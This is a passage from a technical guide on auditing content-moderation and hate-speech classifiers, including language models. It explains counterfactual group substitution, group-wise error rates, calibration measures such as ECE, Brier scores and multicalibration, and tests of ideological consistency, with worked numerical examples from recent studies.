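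Newer models show even smaller effects. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, swapping names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on a five-point scale, the same direction as in the earlier study. The effects may be smaller because the models have changed or because the materials differed. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 invented profiles in each domain, while Gaebler and colleagues used hundreds of real people's applications.

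The researchers also found that ranking otherwise identical applications can mislead auditors. When four applications differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of how they treat race. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave that answer only 2% of the time when the researchers mixed the names with profiles of varying quality, which makes this mixed design the better choice for audits that use rankings.

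### Changing only the group named in a text

To test a hate-speech classifier, an auditor can take a sentence about Muslims, replace "Muslims" with "Christians" and check whether the verdict changes. This method, called counterfactual substitution, suits complaints that a post would have stayed up if it had been about someone else. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sentences, the classifier flags 60 only in the Muslim version and 20 only in the Christian version. The verdict changed in 8% of pairs, with a net difference of 4 percentage points. Both figures are worth reporting, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net difference. Running some sentences twice without changing them shows how many verdicts change by chance.

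An auditor has to be clear about whose identity the test changes. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) kept the comment fixed and told the model that it was a female or a male annotator. That tests the effect of a persona, but not whether the model treats comments about women and men alike.

Counterfactual substitution needs no reference labels if both versions of a sentence deserve the same verdict. Often they don't, and a classifier that gives them different verdicts may be right. No slur for white people carries the history of the worst slur for Black people, so that slur has no equivalent substitute. A reclaimed word can be friendly when a member of the group uses it, and replacing it with a neutral name for another group removes the ambiguity that makes it hard to classify. Even a sentence without a slur can depend on a group's history. Telling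 Black Americans to go back to the cotton fields refers to slavery, and that reference is lost when the sentence is about Swedes.

Fasching and Lelkes ran into this problem with sentences meant to be positive. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 out of 1 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. The study treats high scores here as false positives, which is debatable because praise for the Klan may be harmful even if the same praise for teachers is harmless. Scores also differed for sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. An auditor needs the operator's policy to decide whether the slur alone makes such a sentence insulting or whether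 the sentence should be judged as a whole.

The main part of that study avoids most of these difficulties by using the same hateful phrases for every group. Fasching and Lelkes combined them with 125 group names to make 958,500 sentences, which they ran through seven systems. For attacks on Christians, the average score ranged from 0.59 with GPT-4o and Google's Perspective API to 0.97 with Mistral's service. Attacks on groups defined by sexual orientation averaged 0.82 across the seven systems, while attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists averaged 0.50. The scores varied least for sexual orientation and most for education and interest groups.

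Not all of these gaps are unfair. A policy that protects people from attacks on their sexual orientation but not on their hobbies should produce different scores for the two. The systems also use different scales. Mistral's service seems to flag anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above 0.40, so different scores can lead to the same verdict. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a comparison with human judgments as work in progress. Without that comparison, the study shows that the systems disagree but not which of them is wrong.

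Auditors have good reason to count verdicts as well as scores, because average scores alone don't show the score at which a model switches to "hateful". The general-purpose models returned both scores and verdicts, and the switching point differed by group. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that score was close to zero when a sentence contained one of the worst slurs.

### Over- and under-moderation by commercial services

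Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used both methods on the same systems. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to the Perspective API. They used four labelled datasets to compare results for posts about eight groups, with equalized odds as their standard.

Google's general moderation service had some of the worst gaps. The researchers gave it 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written hate. It flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts. Its recall for this group was therefore high, which shows why recall alone is a poor measure of protection. Overall, the researchers found that the services flagged too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and missed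 a lot of implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people.

For the substitution test, Hartmann and colleagues built 34 pairs of neutral words, excluding slurs, such as a word for women and its counterpart for men. They swapped the paired words in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences adapted from HateXplain, and measured how much the hate score changed. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average compared with its counterpart, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people often got lower scores than words for white people. Most of the gaps were larger in harmless sentences, probably because hateful sentences already have high scores that can't rise much further.

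The likely cause is the data. Annotators had labelled 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing one of these neutral identity words as hate speech. A classifier trained on text like this can learn to treat a group's name as evidence of hate.

The two methods sometimes gave different results. Google's service performed badly on posts about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" for its counterpart made little difference to the service's scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the errors, but don't confirm this. Substitution tests only the words that the auditor thought to swap, so it can't replace a comparison of error rates.

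Error rates can also mislead because some of the reference labels are wrong. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the services' apparent mistakes. They judged that 2% to 13% of the false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the missed posts were not, depending on the service. As with dialect, labeling errors can distort the comparison if they are more common for one group.

### Harder posts or a biased classifier

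Unequal error rates don't prove that a classifier treats groups differently. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that if posts about one group include many more borderline cases, the error rates for that group will rise for that reason alone. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of explicit hate and 40% of implicit hate, whichever group is targeted. If most of the hate against group C is explicit and most of the hate against group D is implicit, the classifier will miss a larger share of the hate against group D.

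| | Explicit posts caught | Implicit posts caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate against group C | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Hate against group D | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of posts. Differences of this size are realistic. The Perspective API missed 21% of the hateful posts in Civil Comments, a dataset of explicit hate, and 75% of those in ToxiGen. For Amazon's service, the figures were 8% and 52%.

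Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false finding. In one of their tests of reworded prompts, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. But the Black names in that test were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

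The remedy is to compare like with like. An auditor can have people rate how explicit each post is, then compare recall within each level. For a single figure, the auditor can give both groups the same mix of levels:

$$\text{Matched recall}_g = \sum_s w_s \times \text{recall}_{g,s}$$

Here $s$ is a level of explicitness and $w_s$ is its share of the common mix. With half explicit and half implicit posts, matched recall in the example is 65% for both groups, so the gap disappears. Substitution goes further by keeping everything constant except the group's name, so Fasching and Lelkes can rule out differences in explicit wording as the source of the gaps they found.

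Matching can also hide bias if the auditor defines a hard post as one that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. Posts about a group that the classifier handles badly would then count as hard, and matching would remove the gap that the audit is meant to find. The people who rate explicitness should not see the classifier's verdicts, and some of them should know the group well, because a coded insult that puzzles an outsider may be explicit to the people it targets.

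Posts can be hard for a classifier because its developers trained it on too few similar examples. In the sample of errors that Hartmann and colleagues read, 8% to 15% of the missed posts referred to their target by a substitute or coded name. These posts might become easy to classify if developers collected more examples of the abuse that a group receives. A gap that disappears after matching may therefore still be the developers' responsibility.

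Whatever explains the gap, 40% of the abuse aimed at members of group D stays online. An audit should therefore report the unmatched gap as the measure of harm and use the matched gap to investigate the cause.

### Looking for a gap at earlier stages

A classifier may also receive less usable text from one group than from another. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) examines this problem in a published system that sorts TikTok videos by combining video frames with speech and on-screen text. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the system, ran it on 790 clips and compared Vietnamese clips, English clips and clips whose language the software couldn't identify.

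At the last stage, the verdicts, the largest gap in false positive rates was 8 points. The false positives were 2 of the 12 harmless unidentified clips (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 harmless English clips (8.7%). These counts are so small that the researchers rightly treat the gap as indistinguishable from chance.

Subasi and Chudziak found a clearer difference in how much of each clip's text the system keeps. It cuts the combined text of every clip to 64 word pieces, the units into which it splits words. The median English clip kept 76% of its text, and the median Vietnamese clip kept 57%. The researchers attribute the gap to the way the software splits Vietnamese, which takes 6.9% more pieces per character. That looks too small to explain a gap of 19 percentage points, so the Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text, although the study found no significant difference in the amount of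 text.

Between these two stages, they tested whether a clip's language group could be predicted from the system's internal representation of the clip. Predictions from the text part were far better than chance, but those from the video part were not. The text result is weak evidence of unfairness, since a system that reads Vietnamese and English would almost inevitably represent them differently.

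The input gap is the useful result because any classifier whose software shortens long posts could have the same problem, and an auditor can check for it without reference labels by measuring how much of each group's text reaches the model. Subasi and Chudziak did not retrain the system with a higher input limit, so they can't say whether the lost text changed any verdicts.

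## Measuring calibration

An operator who sends doubtful posts to reviewers needs a reliable confidence score for each of the classifier's verdicts, because error rates don't show which verdicts are doubtful. The three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model can give very different numbers for the same post.

### Getting a confidence from a model

Rescaling the token probabilities of the allowed answers, as described earlier, takes one request per post and gives finely graded scores, but the auditor needs access to the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has that access, while commercial services provide it less dependably. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Google returned token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude. OpenAI returns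 them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

Token probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1, and they can depend on the answer format. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had models answer "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it unflagged, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model went from flagging too much to flagging too little after the swap, or the reverse.

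An auditor can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with every service. But this number is generated text like the rest of the output. Models tend to repeat a few high values, and the stated number changes with the wording of the request. When Hsiao told models that they had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations, the gap between their confidence and accuracy shrank by about four percentage points on average. The models had no record of past evaluations, so stated confidence is partly a response to instructions.

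Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers needs no special access either. The auditor sends the same post several times and uses the share of answers that match the most common one, so four "hateful" answers out of five give a confidence of 0.8. This takes several times as many queries, and five answers to a yes-or-no question allow only three values: 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. The method also needs some randomness, because a model that always picks its most likely answer will nearly always repeat it. *Don't Go To Extremes* created variation by changing the prompt or the examples in it, but in an audit that would mix several configurations.

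If the operator's software already uses a confidence to route posts, the auditor should test that one, however it is produced.

### Confidence in the verdict and probability of hate

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.30 probability of being hateful. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "not hateful" and the confidence in that verdict is 0.70. If $p$ is the probability that a post is hateful, confidence is $p$ for a flagged post and $1-p$ for any other. A common shortcut takes the larger of the two, but this works only at a threshold of 0.5. If the operator flags posts at 0.7, a post with $p = 0.6$ is not flagged, and the confidence in that verdict is 0.4, whereas the shortcut gives 0.6.

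Comparing confidence with accuracy across all verdicts can hide calibration errors. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts as hateful with a confidence of 0.70, and 50 of them are hateful. It clears another 100 with the same confidence, and 90 of them are not hateful. Overall, 70% of the verdicts are correct, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. But its confidence implies that 70% of the flagged posts and 30% of the cleared posts are hateful, when the actual rates are 50% and 10%. It overestimates the probability that a post is hateful by 20 percentage points in both groups. An auditor should therefore check flagged and cleared posts separately.

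Hu split the results by reference label instead. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was off by 0.03 on harmful items and by 0.73 on harmless ones. The gap mostly reflects the model's flagging of 85% of the harmless items. Splitting by verdict is more useful to an operator, who knows the verdict on every new post but not the correct label.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. The auditor sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with the share of right verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

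$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, and $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ are the bin's average confidence and its accuracy. For example, take 1,000 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.090 |
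| 0.85 | 300 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **76.5%** | | **0.125** |

The classifier's confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. It is too high in every bin, so its average confidence (89%) exceeds its accuracy by the same amount.

The measured calibration error can depend on how verdicts are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.6, of which 80% are right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.8, of which 60% are right. Separate bins give an error of 0.20, but a single bin gives zero because the gaps cancel. Very narrow bins can overstate the error because each holds few verdicts. With ten verdicts per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.80 will show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. The choice of bins made little difference in Hu's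 comparison of ten bins of equal width with ten bins holding equal numbers of items, where the error never changed by more than 0.003.

An audit also needs to state its formula for calibration error. *Don't Go To Extremes* and *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) both describe a version that squares each gap. With squared gaps, the error in the table would be 0.017.

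The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a classifier that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. With two categories, the score is the same whether the auditor uses confidence in the verdict or the probability of hate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. But the score also reflects accuracy, so an auditor can't tell from it alone whether a classifier is calibrated. The example classifier scores 0.193. Changing its three confidences to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 would make it perfectly calibrated, but its score would improve only to 0.176, because nearly a quarter of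 its verdicts would still be wrong.

### Calibrated but useless confidence

Suppose the same classifier gave every verdict a confidence of 0.765. Its calibration error would be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.180, better than the original 0.193. But the operator could not use the confidence scores to choose which posts to send to reviewers.

To choose, the operator needs correct verdicts to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, used earlier to compare the scores of hateful and acceptable posts, can also measure this. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The constant confidence has an area of 0.5, the same as guessing. The original confidences have an area of only 0.57, so besides being poorly calibrated, they are nearly useless for picking out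 mistakes.

Hu found the same problem in real models, using about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. The last column below gives the error rate on the remaining items after people take over the half with the lowest confidence.

| Model | Calibration error | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
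| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

Qwen and OLMo have nearly the same calibration error, but human review cuts Qwen's error rate by about two-thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. Gemma is less well calibrated than OLMo but much more useful. An audit should therefore report both calibration error and the error rate that remains after the amount of human review the operator actually does.

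### Stated and token-based confidence in practice

In 2024, *Don't Go To Extremes* tested all three methods on implicit hate speech, which conveys hate without openly hateful words. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two datasets show how much the best method can depend on the task. Ranking is measured by the area under the ROC curve for separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Method | Latent Hatred: error | Latent Hatred: ranking | ToxiGen: error | ToxiGen: ranking |
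|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.054 | 0.580 | 0.144 | 0.788 |
| Agreement | 0.170 | 0.575 | 0.035 | 0.704 |
| Token probabilities | 0.151 | 0.667 | 0.045 | 0.959 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error on Latent Hatred and the highest on ToxiGen. The study's explanation is that each method's confidences stayed in a narrow range however hard the dataset was. Stated confidence was modest, which suited the difficult posts in Latent Hatred but was too low for the easier ones in ToxiGen. The prompt may have contributed, because all its worked examples stated a confidence between 60% and 90%. Token probabilities were best at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones on both datasets.

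Xia and colleagues similarly found that the calibration error of both token-based and stated confidence fell as accuracy rose in 12 open models that answered factual questions. Stated confidence did worst overall. In Hu's more recent results, however, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six general-purpose models. For Qwen2.5-7B, its error was 0.086, compared with 0.195 for token probabilities. Token probabilities were still better at ranking errors for all six models. So a stated number may be the better estimate of how often verdicts are right, while token probabilities are usually better for choosing which verdicts to review.

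These models are small, and the most capable commercial models often return no token probabilities. Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities for the newest commercial models. The direct comparison covers only OpenAI models and measures how well scores track human ratings of summaries, not calibration, so it gives limited support for switching to stated confidence in a moderation audit.

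Hsiao measured the calibration of models' stated confidence when they judged whether a text was faithful to its source, a task close to classification. With an ordinary prompt, the calibration error was 12.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older GPT-4o was about as accurate as GPT-5.4, but its calibration error was only 8.0 points. Adding a warning about overconfidence and asking each model to argue both sides lowered the errors of the three newer models to 9.1, 8.1 and 11.2 points, respectively. Almost all of the improvement came from the warning.

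Later models are still overconfident, but to different degrees. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 test of question answering, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one version of the test and mildly overconfident in the other. A model's confidence can also be useful on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and then try 87 of them. Its estimates separated successes from failures with a ranking score of 0.714.

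ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random and honestly reporting 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but a tie to three decimal places is thin evidence for this. The gap between two Gemini models of the same generation is much more striking, and it matters because operators often choose smaller, cheaper models to classify large numbers of posts.

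The most recent evidence on hate speech comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which asked four commercial models for a verdict and a stated confidence on each of the 3,728 short posts in HateCheck, a standard test suite. All four were at least 95% accurate, averaged over hateful and acceptable posts. Confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones well for GLM-5.3-Flash (0.925) and DeepSeek Flash (0.904), but less well for MiniMax M3.1 Flash (0.778). MiniMax stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of its mistakes, so reviewing only verdicts below 0.9 would miss most of them.

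### Correcting confidence after the fact

An operator can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each probability by a single number $T$, which the operator fits on labelled posts:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a temperature of $T = 3$, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.73. Hu's models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction never moves a probability across 0.5 or changes the order of the posts. Llama 3.1 8B therefore still flagged 85% of harmless items, and human review caught no more mistakes than before. An operator who uses a threshold other than 0.5 has to convert it too. If the threshold stayed at 0.8, a post that fell from 0.95 to 0.73 would no longer be flagged.

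Other methods fit a more flexible curve. Platt scaling uses two fitted numbers, so it can shift all the scores up or down as well as pull them towards the middle. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of right verdicts, which would turn 0.95 into 0.80 in the example above. All of them need labelled posts that the auditor doesn't reuse for the final test, because reusing them will make the corrected classifier look better than it is.

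The posts used for the correction should also have the same proportion of hateful posts as the platform. Suppose that half the posts in a test set are hateful, and that 80% of those given a flagging probability of 0.80 are hateful. If only 10% of the platform's posts are hateful and the posts are otherwise similar, 31% of the platform's posts with that score will be hateful. Balanced datasets suit comparisons between groups, but they can give badly misleading calibration results.

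### Checking calibration inside groups

A single recalibration curve treats all posts with the same score alike, so it can't fix errors that differ between groups. Suppose a classifier gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80. Half the posts are about group A, and 90% of the verdicts on them are right. The other half are about group B, and 70% of the verdicts are right. Overall, 80% of the verdicts are right, so the pooled calibration error is zero, but the error within each group is 0.10. An operator who accepts these verdicts without review would expect 20% to be wrong, but the error rate is 10% for group A and 30% for group B.

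Errors can cancel in this way even after an operator has checked some groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, corrected the confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers so that they were calibrated within each topic. Among computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

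Both sets of answers had almost the same average confidence, so no correction based on confidence alone could have separated them.

The way a question mentions identity can also affect calibration. *Calibrated?* (2026) added harmless details about sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Calibration got worse even when accuracy changed little. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model, but its calibration still got worse when the added detail was about homosexuality, and improved when the detail was "Catholic". A moderation audit could run the same test by using the word-swapping methods described earlier and comparing the classifier's confidence as well as its verdicts.

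Sending low-confidence posts to reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce unequal errors. When sentences differed only in the group they mentioned, two of Wang and Song's models missed hateful statements about women more often than those about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in their other mistakes, so a confidence threshold didn't close the gap. Some researchers treat differences in uncertainty as a measure of bias in their own right, as *Are you sure?* (2025) does for hate-speech classifiers.

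These checks require the auditor to know which groups to compare. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a way to search for them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then average the difference between outcome and confidence over each input's neighbours. The model is overconfident in regions where this average is clearly negative. They measure the errors on separate test data to reduce the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern.

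They applied this to 12 models and four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure, and that region contained 41% of the test items on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse on items that were already well calibrated. The models were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and none of the datasets was about hate speech. Still, the hidden regions were large enough to give auditors a good reason to look beyond their list of groups.

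### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires confidence to be reliable inside every group in a chosen family. For every group $g$ and every confidence value $v$ that the classifier uses:

$$P(\text{verdict is right} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\ \text{item in } g) = v$$

The groups can overlap, so one post can count towards the results for Muslims, for women and for posts in dialect. The same definition applies to the probability of hate if $p$ replaces confidence and "the post is hateful" replaces "the verdict is right".

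No real classifier meets this exactly, so researchers set a tolerance. Fedorova and colleagues require the average squared gap within a group to be at most $\alpha/\mu_g$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $\mu_g$ is the group's share of all items. This limit is looser for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, confidence can typically be off by about 0.04 for a group that makes up half of the posts, and by about 0.32 for a group that makes up 1%. An operator could therefore truthfully call a classifier multicalibrated even though its confidence was nearly meaningless for a small minority. An audit should report the gap for each group as well as the tolerance.

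A common correction, iterative grouped histogram binning, works as follows:

1. Take a set of labelled posts and round their confidences to a fixed list of values.
2. For every combination of a group and a confidence value, compare the confidence with the share of verdicts that are right.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of posts.
4. Replace the confidence of those posts with the observed share.
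5. Repeat until the error in every group is within the tolerance.

In the example with groups A and B, the procedure would change one group's confidence to 0.90 and then the other's to 0.70, which would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. When groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another, so the procedure has to recheck every group after each change. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) proves that a version with rounding always stops after fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

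The corrections can also change verdicts. If confidence in a group's flags falls below 0.5, those posts are more likely to be acceptable than hateful, and an operator who follows the new probabilities will stop flagging them. The auditor then has to measure the error rates again.

Multicalibration usually needs more labelled data than ordinary calibration. A classifier that gives every post the average rate of hate is calibrated, so ordinary calibration needs only enough data to estimate that average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of posts this requires grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the operator will accept. For multicalibration, the number grows with about $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups can rise as the target gets stricter. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data for ordinary calibration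 and about eight times as much for multicalibration. If the list of groups is fixed, the rate for multicalibration is also $1/\varepsilon^2$, but ten overlapping groups can divide the posts into as many as 1,024 combinations, and the simplest method needs enough data for each.

Adding groups requires less extra data than this suggests if the auditor only wants to measure the error. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and bins. With ten bins, going from 10 groups to 1,000 would less than double the data needed. But their measure weights each group's error by its size, so a rare group again counts for little. They also show how to estimate the error from a sample of confirmed hateful posts and a larger sample of unlabelled ones, provided the base rate is known. This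 could help a platform that records confirmed hate speech but has never had people label its ordinary posts.

A short list of groups is easy to check one by one. When there are too many groups to list, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring the error of an existing classifier can take more computation than building a new multicalibrated one. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to name the groups in advance.

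The best recent evidence that the correction works comes from language models used as judges, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats three known biases as group calibration errors: favouring an answer because of its position, length or the family of model that wrote it. The researchers corrected a judge's stated confidence on five datasets, using the judge's scores and a numerical representation of the two answers. The median calibration error fell by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Some of the methods this correction beat used no labelled data, so those comparisons were uneven, but it also won all 14 comparisons with single-curve corrections that did use labels.

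The correction worked less well with little data. On the largest dataset, with 73,900 comparisons, the remaining error for position was 2.8%. On the smallest, with 709, it was 13.4%. Giving the method the order of the answers reduced the error on all five datasets, though only to 12.5% on the smallest. For a moderation classifier, this suggests starting with a few named groups that have enough labelled posts and leaving the confidence for the rest unadjusted, with a warning that nobody has checked it.

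## Measuring ideological consistency

A classifier's verdicts can depend on politics even when its confidence is well calibrated and its error rates are equal for every group an auditor checks. Ideological consistency has two requirements. The first, framing stability, is that the same post gets the same verdict when the prompt's political framing changes. The second, target symmetry, is that comparable posts about opposed political groups get comparable verdicts.

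A classifier can meet one requirement and fail the other. If, under every prompt, it removes insults aimed at Democrats and leaves up the same insults aimed at Republicans, it is stable but asymmetric. If it becomes stricter about all posts when the prompt describes a progressive moderator, it is symmetric but unstable. A single "political bias" score would not distinguish these failures, which have different remedies. An operator can often fix instability by deleting a line from the prompt, while asymmetry may require a new policy text or a different model.

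### Counting the verdicts that change

To test framing stability, the auditor runs the same $n$ posts through the classifier twice, changing only the political framing, and counts the verdicts that differ. If $\hat{Y}_i^{L}$ and $\hat{Y}_i^{R}$ are the verdicts on post $i$ under a left-wing and a right-wing framing, then:

$$\text{Share changed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{Y}_i^{L} \neq \hat{Y}_i^{R}\right]$$

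The framing in the prompt is usually a persona, but it could also be a sentence about the website or its readers. Comparing the flagging rates under two framings is not enough, because the classifier might flag 60 posts under each framing that it leaves alone under the other, and the two rates would still be equal.

The share also needs a baseline, since any change to a prompt can alter some verdicts. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which have nothing to do with politics. They turned off random variation and asked the models whether each text was hate speech. On a dataset of hateful and merely offensive tweets, Qwen2.5-7B gave different verdicts on 63% of tweets for ENFP and ESFP, but on only 8% for INTJ and ISTJ, although both pairs differ in the same single trait.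 The 63% was the largest disagreement in that comparison, and most of the tweets are borderline cases, but the result shows how much a persona can affect verdicts without any political content.

A political persona that changes 10% of verdicts may therefore have no more effect than any other persona. The best control is probably a second persona with the same politics. If personas with opposing politics disagree on 10% of posts and personas with the same politics disagree on 6%, politics accounts for about 4 percentage points. Repeating the same prompt shows how much of the 6% is random.

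### Comparing posts about opposed groups

To test target symmetry, an auditor needs posts that deserve the same verdict but target opposed groups. The auditor can write a sentence about Democrats and swap in Republicans, or collect real posts and have raters from both parties judge their severity. The set should also include harmless posts, such as harsh criticism of a party's tax plan, to measure false positives.

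The auditor then compares recall and the false positive rate for the two groups. Researchers often report an odds ratio as well. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the recalls for attacks on groups A and B:

$$\text{Odds ratio} = \frac{r_A/(1-r_A)}{r_B/(1-r_B)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means equal recall. Suppose an auditor tests 500 hateful sentences, each in one version that attacks Democrats and one that attacks Republicans. The classifier flags both versions of 350 sentences, only the Democratic version of 60 and only the Republican version of 20. Recall is 82% for attacks on Democrats and 74% for attacks on Republicans, and the odds ratio is 1.6. Another formula for the odds ratio uses only the pairs where the verdicts differ, which gives 60/20, or 3. Both formulas are legitimate, so a report has to state which one it uses. The 8-point gap in recall is easier to understand than either odds ratio.

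Party names are fairly good substitutes for each other in a two-party system, but many political insults have no exact counterpart. "Communist" and "fascist" have different histories, and an operator might reasonably treat them differently in its policy. Target symmetry doesn't require a platform to remove equal numbers of posts from each side, since one side's supporters may break the rules more often.

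### Other meanings of consistency

Some researchers call a model consistent when personas with the same ideology agree. Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) wanted models to judge offensiveness as particular people would. For *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, they wrote four personas, from far-right to progressive left, and had eight models judge about 300 tweets from the 2020 US election in English, Polish and Russian. Their scores are higher when a model keeps each persona's judgments similar across languages and separates the personas from one another. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before it answers, scored 100 for separation, while the similarly large DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, scored 1.6. In the two large reasoning models, the judgments of the far-right and progressive personas were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

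In one comparison with DeepSeek-R1, a moderate conservative and a progressive persona agreed on only 54% of 252 tweets, although their prompts also differed in language and nationality. This separation is a success for a personalised filter, but it would be a serious failure of framing stability for a moderation classifier that applies one policy to everyone. The study probably overstates how far models infer such differences for themselves, because the personas included hints about the answer, such as that one conservative might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive "even from the right".

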